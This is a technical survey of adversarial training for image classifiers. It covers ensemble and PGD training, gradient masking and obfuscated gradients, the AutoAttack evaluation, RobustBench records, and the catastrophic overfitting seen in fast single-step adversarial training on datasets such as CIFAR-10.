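The defender can reach the degenerate minimum because its parameters influence the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to weaken this influence. Their method adds several ordinary networks with fixed weights. For each batch, they compute Step-LL attacks on either one of these fixed networks or the defender, and replace half of the images with the attacked versions. The defender can lower its loss on the fixed networks' attacks only by classifying them correctly.

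Tramèr and colleagues then transferred 20 combinations of attack and source to each defender, using source networks that had played no part in training. These are the error rates for Inception v3:

| Attacks used in training | Clean images | Step-LL computed on the defender | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| From the defender | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
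| From the defender and two static networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| From the defender and three static networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

With two static networks, the worst transferred attack caused an error rate of 34.0% instead of 40.8%. Masking also decreased, as the approximation ratio rose from 7% to 13% with two static networks and to 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. Since the third network barely improved robustness to transferred attacks, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attacks from the defender, and that the variety of sources mattered less.

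Step-LL attacks on the defender itself became more successful, with an error rate of 43.3% when the defender was trained with three static networks. One reason is that the defender saw fewer of its own attacks in training. The attack had probably also become stronger again, which would mean that part of the earlier advantage came from the attack being weak.

A larger network trained this way ranked first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences against transferred attacks. It classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly, although the organizers had deliberately chosen easy photographs.

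### Where ensemble training fails

Ensemble training did little against attackers with full access. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) ran a range of single-step and multi-step attacks on ImageNet classifiers and reported each classifier's lowest accuracy, which was 0.7% for an ordinary network, 1.5% for one trained as Kurakin and colleagues had proposed, and 1.3% for one trained with the ensemble method. On CIFAR-10, Vivek and Babu measured accuracies between 0.9% and 7.1% under PGD for three ensemble-trained networks.

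Like any fixed attack set, the static attacks can't change to target the defender's new weaknesses. The only attacks that change with the defender are the single-step attacks computed from its own gradients, and it can still weaken those.

Even the protection against transferred attacks depended on which network they were computed on. Tramèr and colleagues had proved that a defender that resists its training attacks also has limited error on future ones, provided that these aren't too different. Kannan and colleagues found attacks that were different enough by computing them on a network trained with multi-step attacks. These lowered the ensemble-trained network's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy under attack for the source network, but *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced this to 0.6% with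 a stronger attack. That doesn't weaken the transfer result, since a network needn't be robust to be a good source of attacks.

Na and colleagues found a similar gap in the original argument about black-box attackers. Multi-step attacks rarely transferred between the ordinary networks that Kurakin and colleagues had compared, but they transferred well between two 20-layer networks that had both undergone single-step adversarial training, cutting accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 28.5%. An attacker who knows the defender's training method can therefore train a similar network and use it to craft attacks. The same approach was much less effective against 110-layer networks, leaving accuracy at 73.2%.

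Better sources of attacks can improve the method. Na and colleagues added multi-step attacks from an already adversarially trained network to the new defender's own single-step attacks. With ε = 4, accuracy under a multi-step attack was 33.4%, compared with 21.1% for ensemble training and 9.2% for single-step training alone. Vivek and Mopuri (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, instead took attacks from earlier versions of the defender. These attacks reflect how the defender developed during training, but changes to its current weights can no longer weaken them.

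Multi-step training eventually worked on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer network on 30-step attacks and tested it with 2,000-step attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. Accuracy was 20.9% when they mixed clean and attacked images in each batch, as Kurakin and colleagues had recommended, and 39.2% when they trained only on attacked images. They traced the difference to batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using averages over the batch. Clean and attacked images have different averages, and mixed training reached 38.3% when the averages were kept separate. Mixing may have contributed to the failure of multi-step training in 2016, but it can't fully explain that failure, because even the mixed version was far more robust than anything Kurakin and colleagues had obtained.

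## Multi-step training and the attacks it withstood

Two years before multi-step training succeeded on ImageNet, Mądry and colleagues had made it work on smaller images. They trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version with full access to its weights and ε = 8:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
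| On FGSM attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The PGD-trained network also passed two simple checks for gradient masking. PGD fooled it more often than FGSM did, and seven-step attacks lowered its accuracy more when computed on the network itself (to 50.0%) than when computed on an independently trained copy (to 64.2%).

A network can defeat FGSM by distorting the loss close to each image, which leads to the degenerate minimum. This distortion works less well against PGD, which computes the gradient at several points and starts from a new random point each time the image comes up. In the one-pixel example with the ripple, a PGD run that starts at 97 and takes steps of 2 soon reaches 92, where the loss is 3. A run that starts at 104 gets stuck beside the ripple, but the loss there is still over 1, while FGSM reaches a loss of only 0.1.

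### Many maxima of similar height

PGD can only climb to a local maximum, a point from which no small change raises the loss further. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses for each image lay close together, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

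The runs found distinct maxima, about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, and the loss dipped between them. So there seem to be many different ways to attack an image, most of them about equally effective, and PGD needs to find only one.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. They called PGD a "universal" first-order attacker, where "first-order" means that it uses gradients but not curvature. They acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The starting point also mattered somewhat in their MNIST tests, where 100-step PGD reduced accuracy to 91.8% with one start per image and to 89.3% with 20.

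### Danskin's theorem

Finding strong attacks is only half of the problem. The trainer's update also relies on Danskin's theorem to justify treating each attack as fixed.

For any fixed perturbation, the loss is an ordinary function of the parameters θ. The worst-case loss, φ(θ), is the highest of all these functions at each θ. If the functions are smooth and a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss at the current θ, then φ has the same gradient there as the function for δ*:

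∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small enough step against this gradient therefore lowers the worst-case loss, even if the attacker then changes the perturbation. In the one-feature linear classifier, for example, the loss on the attacked data and the worst-case loss both have a slope of 1 when the weight is 0.7.

Deep networks don't meet all the conditions. Many contain units whose output has a kink, so the loss isn't smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues expect this to matter little, because training should almost never land exactly on a kink.

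A more serious problem is that PGD may miss the true maximum. They reply that the maximum PGD finds is still the highest point in some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is weaker, because a training step that lowers the loss in that region could raise it elsewhere in the budget.

The theorem also gives no single gradient when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state that the gradient at any of them can be used, but their proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along this gradient, and it may also rise in the opposite direction. The one-feature classifier has such a tie at a weight of zero, where every shift gives the same loss. If the attacker leaves the data unchanged, a gradient step makes the weight positive and raises the worst-case loss. Exact ties are probably rare in deep networks,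 but the many maxima of similar height are near-ties, so too large a step could also raise the worst-case loss. The steady fall in adversarial loss during training suggests that this usually doesn't happen.

### Network size and the first results

A robust classifier has to assign the same class to every point in the box of allowed perturbations around an image. The boundary between classes may therefore need to be more complicated than one that separates only the images themselves, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

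Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. The smallest versions learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached lower adversarial losses. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

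At the time, these results were a large advance. The best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attack in the paper, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas FGSM alone cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues called the 46% on CIFAR-10 "still far from satisfactory". They published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

### Obfuscated gradients in published defences

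In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that comes from a defence's design rather than from training. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model stated in each defence's paper.

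Some defences contained an operation without a useful derivative. The attackers ran it as usual when computing the output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences made random changes to the input or the network, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. One defence resized and padded ImageNet pictures at random. Averaging reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although its designers had argued that an attack covering far more of the possible changes was computationally impossible.

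The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the original claims. Na and colleagues' method combined single-step attacks with attacks from an earlier network. The claims for the method also held, but they were modest. At ε = 0.015 (roughly 4 on the 0–255 scale), it was about 16% accurate, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

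One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, had also used multi-step adversarial training. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which gives an attacker no gradient to follow. The designers built a multi-step attack for this encoding, trained against it, and reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Using a smooth approximation of the encoding, Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below what PGD training achieved without the encoding. The training attack took seven steps, as Mądry and colleagues' did, but it was weak against this defence, so the model was never trained against a strong attack.

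Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- single-step attacks beat multi-step ones
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones
- an attacker with no budget limit sometimes fails
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker

Researchers began to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample that shows none of them, a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. On 100 ImageNet classes with ε = 4, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy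 was 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

### AutoAttack and the case for a standard test

Breaking defences one at a time takes expert work, and published robustness figures were hard to compare because each team chose and tuned its own attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) noted in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even teams who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could evaluate their defences incorrectly. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robustly classified only if all four fail.

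Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. One version maximizes cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, which for a correctly classified image is

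−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the network's three highest class scores, in descending order. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss aimed at one wrong class at a time.

The new loss is useful because high confidence alone can make a network's cross-entropy gradient too small for an attacker to use. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2, the new loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the network's decisions nor this loss, but it makes the cross-entropy gradient so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

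The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several defences that had been presented as better than this network turned out to be worse, and the most robust models all used some form of adversarial training.

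A fixed test can't replace attacks designed for a particular defence, and Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, therefore also lists the lowest accuracy recorded under any known attack. One network on its CIFAR-10 list has 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.20% under attacks transferred from a related network.

### The CIFAR-10 record in 2026

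The leading network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which ranks 79th. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading network with ten-step PGD in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It has 366 million parameters and was trained on about 500 million samples, drawn mostly from 300 million generated images, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Generated images also help against robust overfitting. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and each update required about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

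Another entry, MeanSparse, seems to do better, with 75.28% accuracy. It takes the same trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. When attackers replaced this operation with an approximation in the gradient computation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget with ordinary classifiers, and the newest of the 98 dated from 2024. Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. The ten most robust averaged 93.65%, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%.

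*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63%, a possible new record, for a randomized network trained without any attacks. The result comes from AutoAttack's version for randomized defences, which averages gradients over 20 draws. This test is more demanding than the ones that misled earlier researchers, but randomized defences have often lost much of their robustness to attacks designed specifically for them.

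Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that more computing power alone will solve the problem. They trained more than 200 smaller combinations of network and dataset, and the curves they fitted to the results predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record network needed.

Part of the remaining error may come from the images rather than the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network misclassified, and they often misclassified them too. Some images no longer showed a recognizable object, and others seemed to show an object of the wrong class. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. When the team removed 727 images whose labels no longer seemed to fit, the network's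 robust accuracy rose to 79.5%. The study was small, but it suggests that ε = 8 is sometimes large enough to change what a picture shows.

### How universal PGD turned out to be

Mądry and colleagues' conjecture has held up fairly well on CIFAR-10 for the network they trained. Better attacks developed over the years have lowered its robust accuracy by only a few points. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, leaves the network with 53.1% accuracy, while the gradient attacks reduce it to less than 45%.

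PGD has been less reliable as a test of other defences. Across 43 models, the strongest of the PGD versions that Croce and Hein tried left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with their new loss. Auto-PGD with the new loss lowered this to 48.5%. In these tests, changing the loss reduced accuracy more than changing the step size did, which fits Robey and colleagues' argument that cross-entropy is the wrong goal for an attacker.

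The MNIST network is a clearer exception. Both versions of Auto-PGD left its accuracy at 90.57%, but Square Attack reduced it to 88.56%. This is consistent with the conjecture about first-order attackers, since Square Attack isn't a first-order attack, but it counts against the same paper's broader claim that robustness to PGD would protect against all attacks then known.

The network's structure probably explains this. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which set pixels below a certain brightness to zero. A pixel below that threshold has no gradient, even if a large enough change would push it over. Random search can find such a change, but a gradient attack has no gradient to follow toward it. The thresholds alone didn't make a network robust, though. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without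 adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

PGD training also gives much less protection against perturbations larger than the budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues' networks did at least as well against smaller perturbations as at the training budget, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed its training budget of 0.3.

Robustness also depends on how the perturbation is measured. A budget can limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes, known as the ℓ2 norm, instead of limiting each pixel separately. This lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. The MNIST network seemed to resist large ℓ2 perturbations, but Mądry and colleagues tested it only with PGD, which isn't the strongest attack on that network. Athalye and colleagues warned that training with a per-pixel limit gives only limited robustness under other measures. *Auto-ART*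 (2026) supports this: across ten RobustBench models, taking the worst case over several norms lowered scores by an average of 23.5 percentage points. That figure is best taken as approximate, because the paper's list of models gives at least one of them another model's score.

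## Catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training

PGD training is slow because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With seven steps, an update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the public code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware and found that training one CIFAR-10 network would take almost 83 hours.

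They went back to a single step, but started it from a random point. The attacker shifts each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, takes one gradient step of size α from there, and projects the result back into the budget:

x′ = Π[ x + η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)) ]

Here η (eta) is the random shift. With ε = 8 and α = 10, training took 12 minutes, and the network kept 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts. Training the same kind of network with seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. Both runs used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, both of which shorten training. So most of the reduction from 83 hours came from these general techniques and a different network, and the rest came from the single-step attack.

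Training on the R+FGSM attack of Tramèr and colleagues had failed, but that attack used a random move and a gradient step of only ε/2 each. In ten runs on MNIST, Wong and colleagues got an average robust accuracy of 86.2% with their own recipe and 34.6% with R+FGSM, which varied widely between runs. They also checked small MNIST networks with an exact method that proves whether any allowed attack on an image can succeed. At ε = 0.1, it verified 96.8% of images for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training, so the robustness of these small networks was real.

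### A collapse within an epoch

Without the random start, the finished CIFAR-10 network classified 85.2% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of those attacked with PGD. It had become fairly robust early in training, then lost that robustness within one or two passes through the training data (epochs). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It also happened with the random start when they raised the step size to 16.

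*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. The network reached the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues had described, but it did so suddenly, after many epochs in which the single-step attack had worked well.

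An ordinarily overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against PGD falls to zero on both training and test images, while accuracy against FGSM rises on both. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) therefore describe the failure as overfitting to the weak attack, FGSM. They also saw it with another one-step attack.

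The collapsed network doesn't even resist FGSM at all step sizes. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed while training at ε = 8 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at a step size of 6 but dropped sharply at 2.

A simple safeguard is to run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stop training when accuracy under the attack suddenly drops. For plain FGSM training, this produced a network with 38.9% robust accuracy, but training ended so early that clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

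### Local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is locally linear, meaning that the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network's loss is to linear by taking the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. They call the average cosine "gradient alignment." In the collapse at epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

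The network is fairly linear when training starts, which suits FGSM. Gradient alignment was about 0.85 in the untrained network, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that it can't be below 0.5 in a very wide single-layer network with random weights. The loss of linearity must therefore happen during training.

To find out how this can happen, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one layer of four convolutional filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image. This network collapsed too. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, most of its outputs were negative, and the network sets negative outputs to zero. Adding a little random noise made nearly half of them positive. Parts of the filter's output that contributed nothing to the gradient at the clean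 image could therefore dominate the gradient at a slightly altered one. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding variety to the perturbations. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD perturbations with every pixel's change pushed out to +ε or −ε. This gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety of this kind can't be essential.

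They argue that the random start mainly makes the perturbation smaller. If a pixel starts at +5 and the gradient step takes it 10 in the negative direction, it ends at −5 instead of −8. Averaged over random starts, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

ε · √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6), with a = α/ε

For α = 10 and ε = 8, this is about 7.1. A linear approximation is usually more accurate over a shorter distance, so FGSM keeps working for longer. At α = 16, the formula gives the full 8, which fits the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw at that step size.

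If the random start helps by making the perturbation smaller, a shorter step without randomness should work just as well. With early stopping, FGSM with a fixed step of 7 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, close to the 45.6% reached with a random start, while FGSM with a step of 8 reached only 36.4%. The random start also failed at larger budgets, where robust accuracy was 0% at ε = 10 and above.

Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, though. A later method, N-FGSM, uses a larger random shift and doesn't move pixels back into the budget. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that N-FGSM often avoids the collapse even though its perturbations are larger than those of plain FGSM.

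### GradAlign

Instead of shortening the step, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the network to stay locally linear. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss, scaled by a chosen weight:

Ω(θ) = E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The expectation is over training examples and random shifts η within the budget. Suppose a two-pixel image has gradient (2, −1), and the gradient at the shifted point is (2, 1). The cosine is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4. If both gradients point the same way, the penalty is zero, whatever their lengths.

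With the GradAlign penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse even at ε = 32, or in runs of 200 epochs. The penalty also prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred in two-step PGD training at larger budgets. But because the penalty contains gradients, computing its effect on the weights takes a second round of differentiation, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

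### The remedies under one protocol

Researchers have since proposed many cheaper remedies, usually tested with different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times for 100 epochs, with the same network and no extra data. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8:

| Method | How it tries to prevent the collapse | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
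|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | – | 37.3% | 33 min |
| Random start | Starts from a random point | 43.1% | 32 min |
| ZeroGrad | Sets tiny input gradients to zero | 45.9% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | Uses a larger random shift, without clipping | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | Penalizes changes in gradient direction | 48.0% | 94 min |
| ELLE | Penalizes departures from local linearity | 32.5% | 49 min |
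| FGSM-PGI | Starts from perturbations found earlier in training | 49.9% | 44 min |
| LIET | Removes label information | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT | Penalizes differences between clean and attacked outputs | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | Takes several attack steps | 50.5% | 117 min |

The protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, so plain FGSM doesn't score zero. Collapses instead show up as large differences between runs. ELLE's standard deviation was 25 percentage points, and the random start's was 5.

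Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, it is fair to say they match it, but whether they surpass it depends on the comparison. The single-step methods beat ordinary PGD training, which scored 44.3%, but they used weight averaging and it did not. With averaging, PGD training is still slightly ahead. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, LIET, which Pan and Yao helped design, scored 19.9% and took 40% as long as PGD with averaging, which scored 19.8%.

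N-FGSM performs within GradAlign's margin of error in a third of the time, so GradAlign's extra training time no longer looks justified. The faster methods rely on different mechanisms. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), who proposed *ZeroGrad*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to pixels with almost no gradient. FGSM moves even these pixels by the full step, and the researchers argue that tiny gradients can lead to large, damaging weight updates late in training.

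A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets. NuAT fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where LIET reached 26.6%. Teymourian and colleagues tested earlier methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, using each method's best published settings, and N-FGSM kept 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Their own method, SORA, kept 35.5% by adjusting the step size during training. It compares the gradient g used for the attack with the gradient g′ at the attacked image, which the weight update produces at almost no extra cost:

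r = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. If the gradient hasn't changed, r is 1. If r is lower, the loss curves downward along the attack's path, and a long step may overshoot the peak. SORA uses a running average of r to set the step for the next batch to α₀/(1 − r), up to a limit of 2ε. With α₀ at about 5, r = 0.5 gives a step of 10 and r = 0 gives a step of 5. Each pixel then moves by a random fraction of this step. On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its limit almost throughout, but on PathMNIST it kept changing. Removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Researchers developed most of the remedies on CIFAR-10, which seems to be a fairly easy test.

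### The collapse at close range

Most studies record robustness once per epoch, which is too coarse for an event this fast. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 under the benchmark's protocol and saved the network every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Each time, Pan saved both the current weights w and a running average w̄, which every batch updates slightly:

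w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The weight average mainly reflects the last few thousand batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. In the run that Pan describes most closely, accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights hardly changed over the same period, with PGD-10 accuracy staying at 44–46% and the cosine at 0.75 or above.

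The cosine between the attacks gave a short warning, starting to decline 200–300 batches before robustness did. In a CIFAR-10 run by Teymourian and colleagues, a similar measure dropped about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. A weak multi-step attack gives no such warning. In Pan's run, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network.

Images failed at different times. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median image. On most of these, the network had already favored the correct class by only a small margin. Images failed in a similar order in an independent run.

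Pan then looked at the training loss between the averaged and the current weights. For 12 moments, six before the collapse and six after, Pan moved in a straight line from one to the other:

w(s) = w̄ + s · (w − w̄)

The network has the averaged weights at s = 0 and the current weights at s = 1. Pan recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. Along the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77%, mostly beyond s = 0.6. The loss on those lines was no lower at s = 1 than at s = 0.

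Pan concludes that the collapse is a drift of the weights along directions in which the training loss is almost flat. Random noise in the updates can move the weights in these directions, and the gradient is too small to bring them back. The averaged weights stay robust because the random movements cancel out.

The mathematical argument for that last step is informal and doesn't quite work. Pan describes the current weights as wandering further and further away while their average settles down, but the average of a random walk also wanders, with a delay. Of the benchmark's 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, four show such a delay, with the averaged weights collapsing 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. In the other seven, the averaged weights did not collapse before training ended.

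### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights are still robust when the current weights collapse, training can restart from the average. Pan's rule replaces the current weights with the average when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, checked after each epoch, is more than 8 points below its best. It waits three epochs between resets and allows at most five.

Pan applied the rule to a new single-step method, which adds two penalties on differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the rule, none of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.5%. This matched PGD training with weight averaging and took about half as long.

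The evidence for the reset itself comes mainly from one run, the only one of four that triggered the rule. Another run that had collapsed without the rule stayed robust when the rule was added, even though no reset occurred. Pan mentions that even adding measurements can change the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse. But the controls on the run that was reset are convincing. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. A reset at a fixed epoch, without any detection, gave 50.0%. In the main runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the new method beat the other single-step methods without triggering the rule, so those gains come from its penalties.

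The reset failed for plain FGSM training, giving 38.3%, about what the benchmark had found without it. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the rule reset training 68 times in 100 epochs, each time returning to an average that was itself getting worse. Pan attributes this to drift in a steady direction, which carries the average along. The added penalties supposedly remove this bias and leave only random movement.

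### The backdoor account

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training data, and the network learns to give a particular answer whenever the trigger appears. According to the paper, FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class, which the network learns to recognize through a separate pathway while the rest of the network handles clean images. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had described, but adds a separate pathway.

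Their best evidence comes from interventions at ε = 16. When they pushed each perturbation away from the average perturbation of its class, which should weaken any shared trigger, random-start training no longer collapsed and ended with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero. They also noticed that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average of their layer. Penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 15.7%. An ordinary penalty on large weights didn't work.

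In a stable network, the perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart, but after the collapse they overlapped almost completely. This fits the trigger account less well, because a trigger has to differ between classes. If the perturbations still carry a class signal, it must be a small part of them. An intervention that prevents the collapse also doesn't prove that triggers cause it, because many unrelated penalties prevent it too.

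Pan's measurements are also evidence against a compact pathway. When the 20% of weight groups that had changed most were reset to their pre-collapse state, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. This doesn't rule out scattered outlier weights, which Pan didn't test separately.

Zhao and colleagues found that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at ε = 16, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable. The difference may come from the training settings, which strongly affect these results.

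### Does the loss reward the collapse?

Pan describes weights that drift because the loss doesn't constrain them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the collapse as a shortcut that lets the network reach a low loss without learning difficult robust features. If they are right, making easy features more useful should trigger the collapse.

They tested this by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, a different one for each class:

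x̃ = x + β · v(y)

The pattern v(y) changes each pixel by +1 or −1, and β sets its strength. At ε = 4 and ε = 6, FGSM training didn't collapse on the original images, but it did when the images contained patterns of strength close to ε. The network ignored much weaker patterns, and it could classify images robustly from much stronger ones alone. Patterns of intermediate strength were very useful for classifying clean images but not enough to withstand an attack.

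In one run with ε = 6 and β = 8, the collapse came around epoch 8. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues determined what the network relied on by testing it on images without the patterns and on images with another class's pattern. Before the collapse, it used both the patterns and the original image content, as a PGD-trained network did throughout. Afterwards, it relied on the patterns alone.

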